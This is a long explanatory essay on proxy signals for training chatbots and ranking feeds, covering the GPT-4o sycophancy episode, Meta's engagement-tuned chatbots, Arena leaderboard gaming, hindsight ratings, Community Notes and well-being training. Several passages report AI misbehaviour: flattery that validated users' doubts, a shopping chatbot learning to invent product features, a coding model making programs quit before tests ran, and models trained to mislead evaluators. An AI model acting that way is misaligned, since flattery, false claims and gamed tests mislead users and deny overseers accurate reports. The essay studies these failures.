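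In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer explanation on May 2, it said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the problem and that memory had made it worse in some cases.

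Neither explanation includes a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs reward, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from it. The case is stronger evidence about testing, because users' stated preferences and daily visits both favoured a version that OpenAI began withdrawing four days after release. Netflix and Bing had relied on return visits because these reflect longer-term effects than clicks do, but in this test return visits agreed with the thumbs ratings.

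The public outcry doesn't prove that most users disliked the update, since people who enjoyed it had little reason to complain. OpenAI withdrew it after two days of watching usage and feedback, saying that the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company decided that the update was bad for users even though those in its test had preferred it.

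OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to giving more weight to hands-on testing and to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. For training, it promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction", which keeps approval as part of the target but changes when the company measures it.

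Going back one version did not end the problem, because the restored model was also flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are serious enough to justify precautions, but estimating how many crises ChatGPT caused would require knowing how similar people fared without it. OpenAI's later estimate that 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania also lacks this comparison.

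The investigation also describes a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology of 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, the finding makes it harder to accept OpenAI's view that when people return, it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

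### Protests when GPT-4o was withdrawn

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Many users were upset, and after protests the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week the model disappeared. In over 33 percent of them, users described the chatbot as more than a tool, and in 22 percent they talked about it as a companion, The Free Press Journal reports.

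OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by year's end. The company began letting customers choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid" or "friendly".

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that complaints about its first withdrawal had shaped the personality and tone settings of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The 0.1 percent figure probably understates demand, because users had to pay for access and then select the older model. Since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, it could still represent hundreds of thousands of people. A petition to keep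 the model gathered over 20,000 signatures, and the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own replacements.

Such attachment is poor evidence that GPT-4o did people good, since Kirk's participants also grew attached to an AI that had no measurable effect on their psychological health. It isn't evidence of harm either. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025 and found that people dealing with trauma or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support. They argue that developers shouldn't try to eliminate such replies altogether.

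Other Reddit users complained that the praise wasted their time. A few tested ChatGPT with business ideas they knew to be bad, and it supported those too. The study relies on what people chose to post, so it can't show whether the affirmation helped anyone. The posters' memories may also be unreliable. One user recalled the April version of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, although the widely criticized update came out in April.

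Users protested in April because OpenAI's chatbot flattered people, and in August because its replacement was colder. The two groups were probably mostly different people with different needs. An average rating from an A/B test combines both groups, so a small gain in the average could hide a large loss for one of them.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's social chatbots

Meta lets people create and talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 versions of the underlying model with the explicit goal of increasing engagement. The researchers measured the breadth of engagement, roughly the share of days on which the average user engages, and its depth, the amount of engagement among people who engage at all.

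A developer can't train a model directly on next week's usage, so Meta trained a reward model on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. After each release it collected new conversations, updated the reward model, trained the next version and tested it on users for a week. Of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024, seven raised engagement. The table gives three of the results, each compared with the version then in use:

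| | Version 11 | Version 12 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in breadth | +4.47% | +0.05% | +8.8% |
| Change in depth | +18.2% | −2.9% | +11.2% |

Before release, Meta also calculates how often a reward model prefers the new version's replies to the old one's. For successful versions, this win rate was typically between 50 and 65 percent. For version 12, the reward model trained on users' conversations gave a win rate of 70.7 percent, the highest so far, while one trained on internal conversations gave only 43.7 percent. Engagement fell despite the high win rate on the first model, which resembles the decline that Gao and colleagues found in the laboratory. But engagement is only a proxy for users' interests, so the fall doesn't show whether users were worse off.

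Depth is an average over people who engage, so it can also fall when a new version attracts many casual users. That probably didn't happen with version 12, because breadth hardly changed. Version 12 also used far more emojis than earlier versions, but so did version 11, which was one of the most successful. When the researchers hid emojis from the reward model in a separate test, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They concluded that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so correcting the reward alone won't remove every unwanted behavior.

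After version 12, Meta set a ceiling of 65 percent on the win rate, with 60 percent as the ideal. The next three versions stayed within it, and engagement rose again. The ceiling seems a sensible precaution, but Meta based it on a handful of releases with only one failure. Another company's reward model might become unreliable at a lower or higher win rate. The disagreement between Meta's two reward models was probably just as useful a warning.

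Nie and colleagues also considered rewarding the chatbot directly for replies that users were likely to give a thumbs-up. They decided against it, partly because of version 12 and partly because they found several biases in the data:

- Users often ignored a helpful clarifying question and gave their thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs preferred long answers to questions.
- Many gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the model learned to favour flattery.
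- The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict ratings by recognizing the type of chat, without judging the reply.
- The model gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest reply.

Meta still uses predicted thumbs ratings, along with predictions of whether the user will continue the chat, to help select example replies for training. Because the predicted ratings are only one influence among several, the chatbot is limited in how much it can exploit their flaws.

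Because Meta assigned users to versions at random, its tests are good evidence that most new versions raised engagement for a week. Part of the gain came from new features. Letting users request pictures raised breadth by 1.7 percent, and letting the chatbot offer them unasked contributed to a further rise of 2.1 percent. Users probably welcomed some of the other changes too, such as the fall in the share of replies that broke a character's instructions, from 26.6 percent in version 2 to 5.8 percent in version 8. But the report does not measure how users felt weeks later or whether the chats did them any good, and neither can be inferred from engagement, particularly for romantic role-play with lonely people.

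### Leaderboards built on votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, publicly ranks models using users' votes between pairs of unnamed models. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model. Companies advertise high scores, so the ranking gives them a reason to train for votes.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated how much presentation affects votes. They extended the formula with terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. In an invented example, model A would score 0.2 higher than model B if their answers looked alike, but B's answers are three times as long. The researchers divide the difference in length by the combined length, which gives −0.5 for A. If the weight on length is 0.8, A's score falls by 0.4, which puts it 0.2 behind B. A then wins 45 percent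 of the votes, compared with 55 percent if the answers were equally long.

Length had by far the largest effect of these features. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily correct, because a longer answer may explain something that a short one leaves out, and the adjustment can't distinguish useful length from padding.

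Arena also had a language model classify answers by tone, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them. As with longer answers, the cheerful ones may have won because they were better in other ways. Voters might also tire of the cheerfulness, as Kirk's participants tired of the warmer AI.

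Meta benefited from these preferences when it launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025. It advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, in an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But the model that Meta released to the public was different and lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen.

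Arena published over 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reports that Arena ranked the public version well behind the leading models. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of style alone, but it does show that a company can raise its ranking substantially by tuning for votes.

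*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a less visible way to do this. Arena let companies test models privately and publish only the scores they liked, and Meta tested 27 private versions before Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a margin of error of 20 points either way, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high through luck alone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also argues that makers of proprietary models received much more of Arena's data than makers of open ones, which helped them fit their models to its voters.

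LMArena disputed the criticism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that any company could submit as many versions as it liked, as long as there was capacity. It also argued that the difference between scores of 1069 and 1054 for the same model was within the margin of error. That is a fair point about those two scores, but a company exploits such random differences when it publishes only its best result. Collecting new votes after release would remove the effect of luck on the score. The company would still benefit from having picked the version that voters liked most, which is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models.

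Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, a company that tests a model before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must make it public within two weeks of the score's publication. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. These rules would have prevented the experimental Maverick's score from being used to represent a different public model. But a company can still give its public model the same chatty style, and statistical adjustments can correct only for features that someone has measured.

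## Which other signals have held up

A company that stops rewarding a system for votes and thumbs has to reward it for something else, and the replacement will also be a proxy. Three questions help to judge it:

- Does it predict an outcome that someone measured separately? Agreement with another question on the same survey is weak evidence.
- Does it still predict that outcome after a system has learned to raise it?
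- Has it worked with real users, for long enough that the novelty has worn off?

No signal has clearly passed all three tests, but some come close in the settings that suit them.

### Return visits and long-term retention

Retention measures whether people keep coming back over weeks or months, so it can reveal damage that shorter tests miss. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines public evidence and leaked documents with reports from a workshop that included seven large platforms. In one Facebook experiment, the company switched off several quality measures, such as the demotion of clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most metrics and saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

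After YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time also fell at first, by 0.5 percent in the first three weeks, before rising. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it, and in both cases a test that short would probably have made the worse ranking look better.

In both cases, however, the later benefit was more use of the platform, which is not independent evidence that users were better off. Return visits are most informative where people seldom come back out of habit, as Kohavi and colleagues assumed when they chose sessions per user for Bing. ChatGPT users returned more often to the flattering version that OpenAI soon withdrew. A company can also raise retention without improving its product, for example by sending more notifications or making it harder to cancel.

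People's use of a platform can change a lot without measurable changes in their lives. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users nearly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. Yet Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes typically change broad measures, such as polarization or well-being, by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

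Retention is also hard to build into a ranking formula. To learn how much a comment adds to retention compared with a like, a company would need many large, long experiments. It could instead study past behaviour, but people who comment a lot might have come back anyway.

### Surveys about time well spent

Like YouTube, many platforms ask a sample of users about particular posts, such as whether a post was worth their time, and predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys. One reported that its predictions typically correlated with real answers at about 0.2, so they explained only about 4 percent of the variation.

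Even weak predictions can help when a platform applies them to many posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. This is fairly good evidence, because Facebook identified misinformation separately from the survey, optimized for the predicted answers and tested the result on real users. But the test was short, and showing less misinformation is only one way a feed can serve people.

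The evidence on retention is less clear. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but not all of them did. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

Survey answers also depend heavily on the wording. People respond differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. On a five-point scale, most people choose 4 or 5, so YouTube once used the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

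A company can try out survey questions until one gives the answers it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Choosing a question because it predicts a separate measure is sensible, but the survey then reflects the company's judgment as well as its users'.

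Asking people in advance what they want has different weaknesses. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points out that people often know what they prefer but can't explain why. They may also choose a more comfortable feed over a fairer one, as Milli and colleagues found in their Twitter simulation.

Buttons such as "see less like this" let users complain about content without a survey, but few people use them. When users of a Meta product had to opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72 percent did, whereas 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default. The complaints are still informative. Facebook trained a model on clicks on the X that dismisses a post, and using the model in ranking reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 percent. Some people report or dismiss posts to hurt an opponent, so platforms limit how much these signals count.

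### What people would ideally want

Someone may want to read celebrity gossip but wish she wanted to read about pensions. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Poruz Khambatta and colleagues trained one model to predict how much people actually wanted to read a news article and another to predict how much they would ideally want to. They then showed 6,488 new participants 42 posts about articles, recorded which ones each person wanted to read or save, and recommended one of ten further articles.

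The table covers the 2,504 participants for whom the two models would have recommended different articles. All measures except clicks and the price use a seven-point scale.

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
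| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The ideal model did worse on clicks and enjoyment but better on every other outcome. However, nearly all of these outcomes are opinions people gave within minutes of reading one article. Someone who thinks she ought to read about pensions will naturally say that doing so made her better off. Khambatta and colleagues did not check whether anyone learned or did anything as a result of reading.

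Every participant also had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. On a real platform, a reader who keeps receiving worthy articles may stop opening them. A longer trial could show whether people come to like what they wanted to like, and whether publishers learn to present gossip as self-improvement.

### Ratings after the consequences are known

People can judge advice better once they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. The user chooses among three products and needs one with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see what each product offers, but the user has to ask.

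A score called true utility measured how well the user did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a product with the feature scores the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid. For example, a user who pays $1,500 for a television when the cheapest one with the feature costs $1,200 scores 0.8.

A large language model played the customers whose judgments trained a shopping chatbot. When these simulated customers judged conversations before learning the outcome, training raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. When the customers found out whether their purchase met their needs before judging, satisfaction and utility rose together.

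Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways. Ratings are out of 5.

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test using immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots, even though one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Training also changed how informative the ratings were. They correlated with true utility among users of the hindsight-trained chatbot but had no detectable relation to it among users of the other.

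A developer can't wait months for the results of every conversation, so the method simulates them. The simulator predicts what happens after a purchase without relying on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. But the chatbot could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator wrongly predicts will go well. That risk was small here because the researchers knew every product's features, but it would be larger for advice about a marriage or a career, where nobody has a similar list.

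The participants didn't spend their own money or live with a television, so the experiment only partly tests the method with real users. Asking later also fails if the system has changed what the user wants, as the assistant does with Alice in Carroll and colleagues' example. Hindsight ratings are therefore most promising for advice that soon has a clear result, such as which product to buy or how to fix a printer.

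### Approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a system on X, lets users attach short corrections to misleading posts. It originally published a note if a majority of raters found it helpful. In March 2022, it began to require approval from raters with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

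Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the method, which adapts a technique made famous by the Netflix Prize. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and the system models it as:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system infers the viewpoints from how people have rated other notes, so nobody has to state a political affiliation. The last term accounts for approval that comes from sharing a note's viewpoint, and the note's score reflects the approval that remains. X normally publishes a note only if its score reaches 0.40.

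In an invented example, the overall average is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and each has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Each note is rated by 1,000 people, 900 of whom have a viewpoint of +1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the 900 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Average rating from the 100 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Average rating overall | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
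| Note's score | 0.10 | 0.42 |

Note A is more popular, but X would publish only Note B.

The system also holds scores down until a note has enough ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that a note with k ratings gets roughly k/(k + 9) of the score its ratings would otherwise justify. A note whose ratings would justify 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one whose ratings would justify 0.5 needs 36. This protects against a few early enthusiasts but also delays notes. X publishes about 9 percent of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post.

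Many good notes may never pass. Laprevotte examined notes that met the system's other main requirements and found that a third would have passed with more ratings like those they already had. Of the older notes in this group, 44 percent got no ratings from established raters after the first day.

The notes that do appear have done well by independent standards. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and others in which notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45 to 62 percent. But notes have tended to appear after about 80 percent of a post's engagement has happened, so their effect on the total spread of misinformation is much smaller.

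People can also fake agreement. Selvam and colleagues showed that a coordinated group could build up rating histories that make its members appear to disagree, then have them all support the same note. In their simulations, fewer than ten such ratings could push as many as 10.7 percent of lower-quality notes over the threshold. They studied only the core of the algorithm, without X's other defences, and have since helped to add protections. Four of them work on Community Notes for its owner, xAI.

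Hostile raters can also block good notes. In simulations from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the system could fail when as few as 5 to 20 percent of raters acted in bad faith. Even without manipulation, a true note that one side dislikes may never appear.

### Bridging divides in a whole feed

A 2020 Facebook study found that comments attracting engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of higher quality, so favoring posts with that kind of engagement might improve a feed. Stray and colleagues tested this idea and several related ones with a browser extension that changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. The 9,386 participants got either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives.

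One alternative, Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. Two others promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted toxic posts. A fourth showed posts that challenged political stereotypes, and a fifth added news from credible sources.

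Together, the five narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, and their well-being did not measurably change. They spent about 20 seconds more per day on X and slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit.

The fall in polarization was one of ten main outcomes and was significant only at the usual 5 percent level, so chance may have contributed. But an earlier ten-day experiment on X found a similar drop of 2.1 points.

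Adding news reduced polarization the most, but it also worsened people's experiences the most. A company relying on surveys of users' experience would probably have rejected this ranking, while one that wanted less hostility between parties might have kept it. Diverse Approval on its own had no significant effect on polarization and reduced time on X. But a language model predicted what both sides would approve of, so this wasn't a full test of approval by real people.

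### Reducing the weight of extreme users

A few very active accounts produce much of the toxic material on social media. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues to limit those accounts' influence. They randomly assigned 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, to one of three rankings for eight weeks around the same election. The first maximized engagement, the second showed the newest posts first, and the third demoted very frequent posters.

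The engagement feed showed roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. The third feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than the engagement feed's users did.

The experiment provides an independent measure, the content of the feeds, and evidence that real users did not mind the change. Hardly anyone in the experiment interacted with the divisive posts, according to *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) in Kellogg Insight, published by Northwestern's business school. So a small minority of users can drive what an engagement ranking shows everyone.

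It is less clear which part of the new ranking helped. Kellogg Insight quotes Brady as saying that the team made no decisions about content and only reduced the influence of extreme users. Northwestern University reports that the ranking also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. If so, the experiment can't separate the effect of reducing extreme users' influence from the effect of showing milder posts.

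Bluesky's users lean left, and eight weeks may not be long enough for heavy posters to adapt, for instance by spreading their posts over several accounts. A calmer feed can also mislead people about what others think. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports that a bridging algorithm in simulated feeds reduced moral and emotional political content but led people to underestimate how common some of it was.

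### Tests and proofs

When a program checks a language model's mathematics or code, the reward doesn't depend on how confident or pleasant the answer sounds, so it is much harder to earn through flattery than a favorable vote from a person.

Tests check only particular cases, so a model can write code that passes them without solving the problem. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model it was training on coding tasks had learned to make programs quit before all the tests had run. Proof checkers are much harder to cheat because they verify every step. But someone has to translate the original question into formal language, and if the translation is wrong, the checker will still accept a valid proof of it.

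A correct answer may also not be what the user needs. Many of the Turkish students in Bastani's experiment apparently learned less because they asked the ordinary chatbot for solutions, so rewarding it for correct solutions would not have helped them. Training on checkable tasks does not necessarily improve a model's behaviour elsewhere either. OLMo 3 became more likely to agree with users' opinions during this stage of its training. Checked outcomes are the best signal when someone wants working code or a valid proof, but they cover little of what people ask about their own lives.

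### AI graders and written principles

AI graders can judge answers that no program can check, and they cost far less than people, but a poor grader can make a model worse. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) had a small model solve school mathematics problems and kept the problems it always got right. A judge ranked the correct solutions by quality, and the researchers trained the model on the rankings.

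| Judge | Accuracy on new problems, direct preference optimization | Accuracy on new problems, another ranking method |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model | 76% | 70% |
| The small model itself | 69% | 55% |
| Random rankings | 68% | 65% |

Before this training, the model got 68 percent right. A stronger judge therefore helped with either method. The model's own judgments ranged from almost useless to worse than random, and its rankings slightly disagreed with the stronger judge's.

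In mathematics, Hiss and colleagues could detect the faulty grader by checking the answers. A developer who uses a grader to score advice about a quarrel has no such check, so a faulty one could do damage for a long time before anyone noticed. The principles can also be flawed, as with the social harmony rubric that rewarded answers for leaving users' mistakes uncorrected. No published trial has yet followed users of a model trained on written principles and users of the same model trained on ratings to see which group ended up better off.

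### Expert review

Experts can spot errors that ordinary users miss, such as a warning sign left out of medical advice. They can also notice problems that nobody has thought to measure, as some of OpenAI's testers did with the flattering GPT-4o update.

But this is one case, and people tend to remember the warnings that proved right. Reviewers can also be fooled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, evaluators made many more errors after the model was trained to win their approval. They were not necessarily experts in the subject, but experts who are short of time can also miss a convincing mistake.

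Expert review is safer as a check on a finished model than as a reward, because the model has not been trained to please those reviewers. The protection weakens if a company keeps revising a model until the same reviewers approve of it. Experts are also expensive and rarely know what happened to the user afterwards.

### Training on well-being

*Position*, an August 2026 paper by Ashton Anderson and colleagues, argues that AI companies should offer at least one mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and could ask for a "concierge" that does what they say, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. They could overrule its objections or leave at any time.

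Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about whether another person is interested in them. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply on any one evening. Over several weeks, such replies can keep the user from recognizing an obvious lack of interest, and no rating of a single answer would show this.

They suggest three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first would come from scoring each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. The second would come from a model trained to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third would come from following users for days or weeks and comparing conversations by how much regret or clarity they led to.

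Critics might object that follow-ups invade privacy, and that a company would have to decide what a good life is. Anderson and colleagues answer that the measurements should be voluntary and minimal, and that users should choose the mode knowing what it is for. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people.

Well-being tends to change little, so trials have to be large. A trial needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. A large company could easily compare two versions of a chatbot this way, but it could not score each reply. It makes sense to use well-being first to evaluate models and to train on it only where the measures prove reliable, as Anderson and colleagues also propose. Their paper contains no experiment, so the mode is still untested.

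### How the signals compare

| Signal | Predicts a separate outcome | Holds up when optimized | Tested with real users | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term retention | Detects clickbait, but also counts habit | Mixed | Yes, for years | Services people can easily leave |
| "Worth your time" surveys | Less misinformation | In one short test | Yes, 15 days | Individual posts and videos |
| Ideal preferences | Only other opinions | For one article | Yes, one sitting | Feeds that users want to steer |
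| Hindsight ratings | Yes, in shopping | Yes, with simulated customers | Yes, but no real purchases | Advice with a clear result |
| Approval across viewpoints | Yes, for accuracy | Partly: groups can fake or block it | Yes, since 2022 | Short factual notes |
| Less weight for extreme users | Less toxic content | For eight weeks | Yes | Political feeds |
| Tests and proofs | Yes, for correctness | Proofs better than tests | Depends on the task | Mathematics and code |
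| AI graders with principles | Depends on the grader | Mixed | Little evidence on later outcomes | Open-ended answers |
| Expert review | Often | Reviewers can be misled | Yes, before release | High-stakes advice |
| Well-being follow-ups | Measure the outcome itself | Untested | Untested as a reward | Comparing finished models |

### The cost of suppressing agreement

A developer could keep users' approval as a training signal and also train the model not to give in to them, but this can make the model resist users who are right. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated cases where the model should have kept a correct answer because the user merely objected from cases where it should have corrected a wrong answer because it received good evidence.

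They trained four small open models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. The table shows, in percentage points, how training changed one of them, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on two sets of questions.

| Trained to | Fact-checking: gives in to pressure | Fact-checking: corrects itself | Obscure facts: gives in to pressure | Obscure facts: corrects itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
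| Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| Accept evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | −26.4 | +11.5 |
| Do both | −26.4 | +0.9 | −46.9 | +13.5 |

On the fact-checking questions, training the model to resist pressure also made it far more resistant to good evidence. On obscure facts, the same kind of training improved both its resistance to pressure and its response to good evidence, so the conflict isn't inevitable. Training for both goals at once usually helped, but the two behaviours did not improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

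The source of the evidence also mattered. On mathematical questions, training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure reduced its corrections by 18 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 53 points when the user presented it as a personal claim. The model apparently learned to discount the user more than the evidence. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both giving in to pressure and correcting an answer in response to evidence, which may explain why suppressing one often weakens the other.

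Larger models may be better at distinguishing a bare objection from one backed by a reason. But many tests of sycophancy count only how often a model abandons a correct answer, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Such a model would also keep a wrong answer about when the last train leaves, even after a user quoted the timetable.
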